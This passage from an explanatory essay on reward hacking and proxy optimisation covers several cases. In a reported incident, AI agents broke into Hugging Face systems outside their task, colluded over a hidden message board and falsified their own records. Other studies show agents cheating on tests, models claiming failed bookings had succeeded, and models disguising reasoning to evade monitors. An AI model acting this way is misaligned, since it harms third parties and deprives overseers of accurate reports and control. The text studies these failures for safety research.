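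METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some found they could leave messages for one another on an internal service they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the unsolved exercises made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

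Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without doing the exercises. This would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. But agents had also found the benchmark's published description, which requires agents to obtain the flag through the intended weakness. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the grader would read their transcripts to check this.

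The agents therefore spent days on a problem that did not exist. They divided up the work of replacing the practice programs, altering their own records and finding out how the grader worked. METR found that agents had falsified the record of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small trials. On July 11 the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Several noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task, but carried on. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

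The systems in the earlier examples exploited the metric their designers had written, but here the agents pursued what they mistakenly believed the metric to be. OpenAI's engineers could not have discovered that belief by examining the grader. To foresee this failure, the engineers would have had to consider what agents might read about the benchmark, what they would infer, and what they could access from inside the test.

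The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym runs, not to steal answers, since many had already decided that their exercises were impossible. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver", but it also describes agents that kept attacking because of what they thought the grader required. Early press coverage mentioned only the search for solutions. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

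The accounts may disagree partly because they cover different events. OpenAI describes an agent that searched outside services for solutions on July 9, while METR's conclusion is about the attack that began two days later, when the agents already had the flags. METR's reading therefore seems more plausible for the attack. However, its investigators had so much text to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Both OpenAI and METR also infer motives from what the agents wrote while working, which may not fully explain the agents' actions.

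Keeping solutions off the internet would help against agents that look for answers, but it would do little about agents that look for information about how they will be graded.

### What happens after a loophole is closed?

Zhong and colleagues tested several countermeasures on the tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
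| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, software projects | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5, software projects | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | o3, software projects | 49% | 12% |

Stricter instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but did little to reduce it on realistic ones. Making the tests read-only was effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them, but it did not prevent other methods of cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks because the agents lost useful information about what the program should do.

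The option to stop worked well for the OpenAI models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. It gives an agent an alternative to cheating when honest success is impossible, so designers can offer it without knowing how the agent might cheat. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to give up as one cause of the Hugging Face incident, along with the very large amount of reasoning the agents could do on each task.

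Loopholes can also reopen during training. Rogero reports that the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, which hosts program code and sometimes the answers to benchmark tasks, and the agents then tried other commands. Similarly, longer training with the repaired insulin reward described earlier eventually exposed errors that the repair had missed.

OpenAI's timeline shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Agents had been leaving messages on the shared service since May, while OpenAI was still training the models. In early July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team blocked one route the agents had used to gain extra access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. By July 8, agents in the new tests had found different routes to the internet and set up another message board, and the attack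 on Hugging Face began three days later.

OpenAI later found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. Training then reinforced these attempts, which may be why the model used similar methods in the security tests. OpenAI also suspects that the unauthorised messages came from training that allowed agents to cooperate. The security team had closed particular routes, but the model still tended to look for new ones.

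How much a repair helps depends on how widely the cheating is spread across different exploits. Suppose there are 1,000 possible exploits, and developers fix the 10 that agents use most often. If each exploit is half as common as the one before, this removes 99.9% of the cheating. If the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on, fixing the top 10 removes only 39%, and fixing the top 100 removes 69%. These figures assume that agents don't look harder for the remaining exploits once the easy ones are gone, but Rogero's review and OpenAI's timeline both suggest that they do.

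### Is it enough to notice failures and fix them?

In an online debate about AI systems that learn mainly from their own experience, one participant argued that ordinary debugging will deal with most such failures for a long time. Developers notice bad behaviour, change the reward and train the system again. If a model can learn that correct mathematical answers are good, it can learn in the same way that flagrant lying and cheating are bad. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to fix a product that deceives its users. The participant expected them to correct the dishonesty of o3, then a recent model, very soon and without any new ideas.

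The record since then is mixed. People notice failures, but new ones keep appearing. Newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the impossible tasks, which fits the prediction. But GPT-5.6 Sol, released more than a year after o3, had the highest cheating rate METR had detected with its setup. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

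People may also notice a failure without acting on it. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw agents using the message board and gaining unauthorised internet access. The managers who handled the outage in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until July 20, nine days after it began.

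The other participant in the debate doubted that repairs would last, but argued that gaming would also hold back progress in AI. If a reward keeps producing code and papers that look good but don't work, developers cannot use it to train a capable system, so they would have to solve much of the problem before they could build very powerful systems. This argument assumes that gaming makes a system useless. The first participant replied that the dangerous cases are those in which a system pursues an unintended goal with great skill. The gibberish of an overoptimised language model is therefore a misleading example. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained nothing on their benchmark, but they found previously unknown security flaws.

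Repairs may remove only the failures that people can see. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to look for cheating in agents' transcripts. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software projects. In one missed case, an agent justified a wrong answer as preserving compatibility with older programs, and the monitoring model accepted the explanation.

Suppose crude and subtle cheating are equally common, and a monitor catches 90% of the crude kind and 20% of the subtle kind. Out of 100 cases, it catches 55. If training eliminates exactly the cases the monitor caught, 45 remain, 40 of them subtle. The monitor would now catch only about 12 or 13 of these 45. Detected cheating has fallen by 77%, but actual cheating by only 55%. Real training might do worse if it turned crude cheating into subtle cheating instead of removing it. Rogero cites research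 in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to disguise that reasoning and continued to cheat.

For this reason, METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring. METR took it as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems, helped by the fact that the company does not train against the model's written reasoning. METR might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Outside testers cannot determine before release whether such a model behaves better or hides its faults, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

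The defender of debugging proposed dealing with hidden failures by delaying the reward until the truth is known. For instance, a person could give an AI system $100,000 and reward it only for returning $1 billion, and only after a year of checking for fraud. Nobody would have to list the possible frauds in advance. The other side objected that so much human checking gives up most of the benefit of automation. Even the defender expected the method to fail once a system could seize control of the reward, and to be inadequate for work such as AI safety research, where experts can remain convinced by a wrong argument for years. The method also needs a system that can learn from very infrequent rewards, which the defender expected to become possible in future.

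## What happens when the true result arrives late?

It may take months to learn whether a subscriber stays, a buyer regrets a purchase or a patient survives, while a click, a sale or a rating is available at once. Few developers can delay a reward for a year to check the outcome, so they train on the early signal. The system can then change many times before anyone sees the effects of the first changes.

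### How far a system can drift before the first result

Suppose a company releases a new version of its recommender every week, training each one a little harder on clicks, and clicks rise with every version. Relative to the untrained system, version k has a true value of 10k − k². This rises to 25 at version 5, returns to zero at version 10 and then keeps falling faster. The company measures the true value of every version exactly, but only after a delay. The first result to show a decline is the one for version 6, which is 24.

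| Time between versions | Delay before the true result | Version in use when the warning arrives | True value of that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 week | 7 | 21 |
| 1 week | 4 weeks | 10 | 0 |
| 1 week | 12 weeks | 18 | −144 |
| 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 9 | 9 |

With a 12-week delay, the company is already using version 18 when it learns that version 6 was slightly worse than version 5. In every earlier result, clicks and true value had risen together, so even a careful check would have supported the proxy until then.

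Releasing a version every four weeks limits the damage, because only three more versions appear before the warning. But the company then waits 20 weeks instead of five for the best version. Real warnings would also come later than in the table, because noisy data would hide the difference between 24 and 25.

### Recommenders that change what people want

The company could instead train on all the clicks a user makes over several months. Reinforcement learning suits this, and recommender developers have become much more interested in it. But total clicks are still a proxy, and a system that optimises over a long period can raise them by shifting users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

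*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated users. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and an item was more engaging the closer its direction was to the user's. The users started near 130 degrees, and their tastes drifted depending on what the recommender showed them. Their choices became less random around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users it had moved there.

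The researchers used PPO to train one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step only, and another to maximise it over the whole interaction. They also trained a version of the long-horizon recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. The table shows the average total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
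|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole interaction | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole interaction, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Optimising over the whole interaction raised engagement by 31%, but the items users chose had about zero value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly.

The penalty works like regularisation, except that it keeps users' tastes, rather than the policy's choices, close to a reference. It reduced engagement by 30%. The other two columns improved, which is less surprising because the penalised training maximised those measures directly.

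Real designers cannot observe users' preferences and would have to infer them from clicks. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer preferences from past choices. It ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm. Judged by users' initial preferences, it estimated the value of the unpenalised long-horizon recommender at 1.28, while the true value was −0.08.

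Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender would get more reward by changing users' tastes, so their result does not show how often real recommenders do this. People's tastes also change for good reasons, and a strict penalty for changing them would discourage a recommender from introducing anyone to something new.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

Much of the public concern about recommenders involves a simpler kind of system, which predicts what each user will engage with and puts those items first. Twitter's ranking algorithm worked this way in 2023, predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Such a system can favour the wrong content without using reinforcement learning or planning to change its users.

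*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's algorithm in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

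The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards a political out-group, by 0.24. They also left readers with a worse opinion of the other political side, by 0.17. Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06, and for political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18.

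If the ratings followed a normal distribution, the algorithm's average tweet would rank at about the 52nd percentile of the recent tweets, and its average political tweet at about the 43rd. This is a much smaller failure than the blocked ramp or the misspelt summaries. But in Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform, so a large system had raised its metric while barely getting better at showing users what they said they wanted.

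People answer the survey within seconds of reading, so their answers are not the late result either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the collected tweets by these answers, anger and hostility both fell. But hostility fell almost entirely because the new ranking showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

The audit covers a single period, so it does not measure lasting effects. The researchers cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on users' political polarisation within three months. But writers may learn to post what the algorithm favours, which would make the recent tweets angrier too. Comparing the two timelines would then understate the algorithm's influence.

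### Approval before the consequences

Users of a language model can rate an answer long before they know whether it was good advice. Developers find these ratings attractive because they cost nothing to collect and reflect what customers like.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model trains on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version. They used KTO, which learns from single good or bad labels, whereas DPO needs pairs of answers. They treat KTO as a stand-in for stronger reinforcement learning.

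In one task, the model had to book a flight or something similar with a tool that always returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the model mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A real customer would eventually discover that there was no booking, perhaps at the airport, but the good rating would already be in the training data.

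In another task, users described a harmful urge, such as the urge to take drugs, to a model acting as a therapist. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to answers that encouraged the urge. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It relied on cues in the user's background, and the effect occurred even when the user was not described as gullible.

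This would be hard to see in the average rating. Suppose good advice earns a rating of 0.7 from most users and 0.5 from the gameable 2%, while encouragement earns 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Encouraging everybody would lower the average from 0.696 to 0.116. Encouraging only the gameable users would raise it to 0.704, so the highest score comes from a policy that harms one user in fifty. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no gameable users.

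Standard tests were not much better at finding the problem. Scores on published benchmarks for flattery and toxicity often did not change after training, and when 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into the training, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The second, using another language model to remove conversations it judged harmful, helped more. But as with coding agents and their tests, blocking one exploit left room for a subtler one. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

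The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues describe one of their tasks as unrealistic and argue only that a small minority of real users would give ratings like these. The conversations lasted no more than two exchanges. Exploratory runs of up to ten steps were unstable and did not produce significantly more harm, which the researchers attribute to a weak training method.

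### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had trained the update by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company does not mention a KL penalty, so the episode is evidence about the reward but provides little evidence about what such a penalty would have done.

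OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem for different reasons:

- Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of them measured flattery.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. The trial used ratings and usage patterns, so it shared the weakness of the new reward.
- Some expert testers found that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive.

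The release began on April 24 and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The update was live for up to five days in a product with 500 million weekly users.

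The training may not have been the only cause of the behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain the flattery. The article also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's published principles for its models already had a section against such behaviour.

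People noticed this error quickly because flattery is easy to recognise in text. Slightly worse advice about money or health would have been harder to notice, and its results would have taken far longer than five days to appear.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This should help if people come to dislike flattery. But the simulated recommender that optimised over the whole interaction shows a risk in this plan. Long-term satisfaction also rises if users become more dependent on praise or easier to please.

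### Winning over an audience

Businesses may want to train models directly on sales, votes or engagement. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between them.

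The training was supervised fine-tuning, which is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The basic method trains the model to imitate the version that the majority preferred, with no KL penalty. A second method also trains it to predict what each member of the audience thought. Training took one pass through the data, which is light optimisation compared with the earlier experiments.

The table shows results for the second method. GPT-4o compared the messages with their sources to find misrepresentation in the pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks.

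| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material not mentioned in the product description. After training, Llama's posts contained less disinformation but encouraged harmful behaviour more often.

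The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase from a low starting point. With one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, it amounts to about three more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, is much less likely to be chance.

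The sales pitches also improved for human readers. When El and Zou showed them pairs of descriptions, people chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. But these people only read the descriptions. A buyer who received a product made of the wrong material would discover it days later and might return the product or stop trusting the shop, and none of this would have affected the training.

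### Rewarding one step at a time

Instead of waiting for the late result, designers can ask somebody to predict it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method from Google DeepMind called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the return, which includes all later rewards. MONA adjusts the action at step i to increase only

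rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where rᵢ is the reward for that step and Aᵢ is the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task without seeing what it leads to. The overseer can be a person, a group of experts or another model. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. For example, correct tests might earn 1 point whether they are easy or thorough, while the code earns 1 point with easy tests but 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the first step with the total, which is 2 points for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits the first step with 1 point either way, so easy tests no longer have an advantage.

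The results followed this pattern. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model that Farquhar and colleagues trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code, even though the overseer's ratings were the same and did not depend on how thorough the tests were.

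In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

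The monitor may not be the reason the model hid this information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. They suspect it already tended to leave nationality out of its summaries.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects the first box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. Agents that optimised over longer periods were more likely to block the camera. Agents that optimised a single step did not block it, but they needed reasonably good guidance from the overseer to complete the task.

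MONA's drawback is that the system will not learn a good plan whose steps the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo that baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. However, they prove that if the approval equals the future reward that an expert would obtain after each action, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. Even so, they do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they expect developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

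MONA also doesn't prevent failures that take a single step. A flattering answer gets its thumbs-up immediately, so MONA would not have prevented the problem with GPT-4o. For flattery, Farquhar and colleagues point to a different proposal from 2025, in which raters see a simulation of an answer's consequences before they judge the answer.

That remedy conflicts with MONA, which works only if approval does not depend on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries because this again improved its score. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer approval based on prediction, and would leave flattery and other one-step failures to methods that help overseers judge individual answers.

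## What happens when a policy is learned only from past records?

A hospital cannot let an untrained policy try out doses on patients, and survival outcomes would take time to observe. Developers can instead train the policy on old treatment records, an approach called offline, or batch, reinforcement learning. The records are called the log, and whatever produced them, such as the habits of a hospital's doctors, is called the behaviour policy.

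Offline training can fail even when the reward is exactly right. The system chooses actions using an estimate of the return that will follow each one, called the Q-value. Training favours the actions with the highest estimates, so the estimate becomes the proxy, but it is reliable only for actions that appear often enough in the log.

### An action that nobody tried

Q-learning, a common method, sets the estimate for each recorded action to

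Q(s, a) = r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state),

where r is the recorded reward and γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose a patient can receive a low, medium or high dose of a drug at every step, and the patient's condition stays the same whichever dose is given. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The log contains only low and medium doses, and the neural network extrapolates linearly from these to the high dose.

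| Dose | In the log? | Reward each time | True return if repeated forever | Learned Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 5 | 50 | 68 |
| Medium | Yes | 6 | 60 | 69 |
| High | No | 2 | 20 | 70 |

Extrapolating from rewards of 5 and 6 gives 7 for the high dose, and 7 at every step would give a return of 70. The error also spreads to the doses in the log, because their estimates are calculated as if a high dose follows. The estimate for the medium dose, for example, is 6 + 0.9 × 70 = 69. The trained policy always gives the high dose, with an estimated return of 70 and an actual return of 20.

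If the system could try the high dose, it would receive a reward of 2 and correct its estimate. Training on a fixed log never corrects the estimate, however long it continues. If the system were restricted to doses found in the log, it would choose the medium dose and get a return of 60.

### Worse than the agent that collected the data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They attribute it to actions missing from the log, too few records to average out chance, and training that gives most weight to common actions in the log even if the new policy rarely takes them.

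They tested DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. An offline DDPG agent learned only from data that another DDPG agent had collected, in three versions:

- The log held a million steps by an agent that added a lot of random noise to its actions, so it covered a wide range of behaviour.
- Both agents trained at the same time on identical data, but only one of them controlled the robot.
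- The log held a million steps by a fully trained expert.

In all three versions, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data. The second version is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm, reward and log. The agent collecting the data kept generating records of its own choices, which corrected its mistakes. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon moved away from the expert's actions, and its value estimates grew without limit.

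Extrapolation can make estimates too low or too high, but a policy that picks the highest estimate mostly picks overestimates, as in the earlier model of choosing among noisy candidates.

Fujimoto and colleagues propose BCQ, which trains a second network to suggest actions like those in the log. BCQ adjusts these actions slightly and picks the one with the highest Q-value. For a simplified version, they prove that the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. The proof assumes a finite environment in which actions have no random effects.

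Large action spaces make gaps in the log more likely, but policies learned from a log can also do badly when there are few actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that in Atari games, where a player has only a few joystick moves, standard algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced their data. A version of BCQ for such games did better than the other algorithms.

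### With and without a pull towards the log

*D4RL* (2020), a widely used benchmark, allows a more direct comparison. SAC is a standard algorithm that does not constrain the policy to stay close to the logged behaviour. BRAC is similar but penalises distance from that behaviour, either when it updates the policy (BRAC-p) or in the value estimates as well (BRAC-v). CQL lowers the value estimates of actions that are not in the log. The table also includes plain imitation, which copies the logged actions and ignores the reward. Higher scores are better, but the scale differs between rows.

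| Task | Imitation | SAC, no pull | BRAC-p | BRAC-v | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a car in lane | 324.7 | −0.3 | 186.1 | 199.6 | 213.2 |
| Large maze | 20.1 | 1.5 | 34.5 | 115.2 | 40.0 |
| Small maze | 29.0 | 145.6 | 30.4 | 1.7 | 31.7 |
| Running robot, random data | −17.9 | 3,502 | 2,714 | 3,590 | 4,115 |
| Walking robot, random data | 73.0 | 192.0 | −7.2 | 87.4 | 322.9 |

In the driving task, the best policy came from imitation, which copies the log without using the reward. The three restrained algorithms reached 57% to 66% of its score, and SAC learned nothing useful. In the small maze, however, SAC beat every restrained algorithm by a wide margin, and on random data it beat BRAC-p.

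The mixed results probably have two causes. Random behaviour covers many actions, so fewer value estimates have to be made without data. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise found that SAC beat a random policy only when the log covered many states and actions. Keeping the learned policy close to random behaviour also helps little, because that isn't a sensible reference policy. Each score is an average over only three training runs, so small differences mean little.

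The form of the restraint matters too. *A Dataset Perspective* reports that both versions of BRAC did worse than imitation on expert data, where copying works well. But a revised version called ReBRAC was among the three strongest offline algorithms on average in *CORL* (2022), a later comparison on the same benchmark.

### Exploiting a simulator learned from the log

Developers can also use the log to train a simulator, then train the policy in it. The same problem then appears in the simulator's predictions. If no record contains a very high dose, the simulator might wrongly predict that one brings instant recovery, and the policy will learn to give it. The Riverraid controllers exploited a programmer's bug in much the same way, but here the error comes from missing data.

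*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods that guard against this. MOPO penalises actions that are rare in the log, and MOReL rules them out. Both methods are pessimistic, in that they assume the worst about whatever is missing from the log. Some researchers apply the same idea to reward models for language models.

### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

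Pessimism has a surprising side effect. Li and colleagues took D4RL's logs of the hopping robot, whose true reward favours moving forward quickly without falling, and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. They then trained policies on each version with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm.

The policies often hopped better than both the behaviour policy and plain imitation, and some beat policies trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the three rewards encouraged this.

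A simplified version of the robot shows how this can happen. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, and good hopping earns −0.5 per step under the reversed reward. Hopping forever is then worth −50. The log contains no records of what follows a fall, so a pessimistic algorithm assigns falling the worst possible outcome, −1 per step forever, which is worth −100. Hopping therefore scores higher than falling, and the robot keeps hopping despite the penalty.

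Standing still would earn 0, which is more than both. The robot will not choose it if the log has no long stretches of standing still, because the algorithm is pessimistic about that too.

Li and colleagues removed the records marking the end of a run in the hopping and walking tasks before training on the wrong rewards. If those records had remained, with a fall marked as the end of a run, falling immediately would have been worth about 0 in this example, and training on the reversed reward would have created an incentive to fall.

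Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the log a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximises whatever reward it is given without leaving the states and actions in the log. They say the log has a positive bias if every good solution to that restricted problem also earns a high true reward. The learned policy will then be close to the best one, even if it was trained on a wrong reward.

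Such a bias can arise without expert data. In one small grid, touching lava ends a run early, while a robot that reaches a key can stay there forever. The longest runs in the log are therefore the successful ones, and a pessimistic learner reached the key under all three wrong rewards. Imitation failed because copying logged actions one at a time can still lead to situations the records don't cover. The insulin controllers showed a similar weakness when a penalty applied to each dose but not to the patient's glucose level.

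### When the survival instinct fails

The effect disappears when the log contains many ways to survive, some of them bad. In D4RL's running-robot task, every run lasts 1,000 steps however well the robot does, so survival is unrelated to speed. Policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy or imitation. When the log mixed mediocre and expert runs, results got worse the more the reward differed from the true one.

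Logs with more varied behaviour had the same weakness in the hopping and walking tasks. Varied data reduces extrapolation error, but it also gives a policy more freedom to optimise a wrong reward. Varied records therefore suit a designer who trusts the reward, but a narrow set of good records may be safer if the designer doubts it.

The choice of algorithm also matters. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. The two provably pessimistic ones, ATAC and PSPI, generally performed better when trained on wrong rewards than the popular IQL and CQL. The proofs don't account for how hard it can be to find a policy that stays within the recorded data.

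If the records reflect prejudice against some group, a pessimistic policy may preserve it, and changing the reward will not easily remove it. Li and colleagues also point out that good benchmark scores can mislead, since an algorithm may do well without using the reward at all. They suggest training on wrong rewards as a check.

They name health care as a field whose records may have a positive bias, because qualified people make the decisions and step in to prevent disasters. But a policy that only stays close to what doctors already do has limited value, and the best-known medical systems aimed to improve on current practice.

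### Learning to treat sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. In septic shock, fluids alone can't keep the patient's blood pressure up, so doctors add drugs called vasopressors. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors.

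In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how they divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted patients into 750 states.

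The main result was that patients were less likely to die if their doctors had given doses similar to the recommended ones. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* presents this as a sign that such systems far exceed a human clinician's lifetime experience. The evidence is much too weak for that conclusion, because sicker patients receive different treatment.

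Suppose a worthless rule always recommends no vasopressor, and the drug has no effect on survival. Half of the patients are mildly ill, and 10% of them die. The other half are severely ill, and 40% of them die. Doctors withhold the drug from 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones. Mortality is then 16% among patients treated as the rule recommends and 34% among the rest, so the rule appears to halve the death rate. Researchers can adjust for differences in severity that appear in the records, but not for those that doctors noticed and didn't write down.

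A more formal method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have chosen, but the number of matching patients shrinks quickly with each treatment decision. If doctors choose the policy's recommended dose half the time, only about one patient in 1,024 will have followed the policy through ten blocks, or about 17 of 17,083 patients. If doctors choose that dose 30% of the time, there will probably be none.

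Rare treatments are hard to judge even when the log includes a few cases of each. Suppose 100 treatments were each given to five patients, and every patient had a 60% chance of surviving. In about eight of the treatments, all five patients will survive by luck. A policy that picks the treatment with the highest recorded survival rate will choose one of those eight, and may seem to have chosen well if it is evaluated on the same records.

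Yu and Huang (2023) say in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* that this whole line of research faces a "severe evaluation challenge". In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) instead defined four clinical hazards as part of a safety assessment of the AI Clinician. This approach can reveal dangerous advice without an estimate of survival, but only for the hazards that have been defined.

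### Records that reveal the future

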